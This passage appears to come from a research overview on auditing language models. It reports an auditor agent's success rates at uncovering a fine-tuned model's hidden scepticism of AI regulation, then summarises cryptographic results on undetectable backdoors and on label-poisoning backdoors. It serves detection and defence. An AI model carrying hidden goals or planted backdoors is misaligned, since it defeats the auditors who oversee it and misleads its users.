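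Activations helped more with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the scepticism in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in 14 with an activation oracle, although it did so in 15 with generated openings. In other cases, a tool revealed relevant evidence but the agent didn't recognise its importance. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools. On the other hand, the models had been narrowly fine-tuned, so their behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise from broad training.

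### Limits from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In some cases, this holds even for tests with full access to the weights and training data.

Such a trainer must be able to do more than add poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a tamperer who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, an inspector with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the tamperer can't plant it this way. The proof assumes that the inspector has examples of the trigger, but an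 inspector looking for behaviour that has never occurred usually has none.
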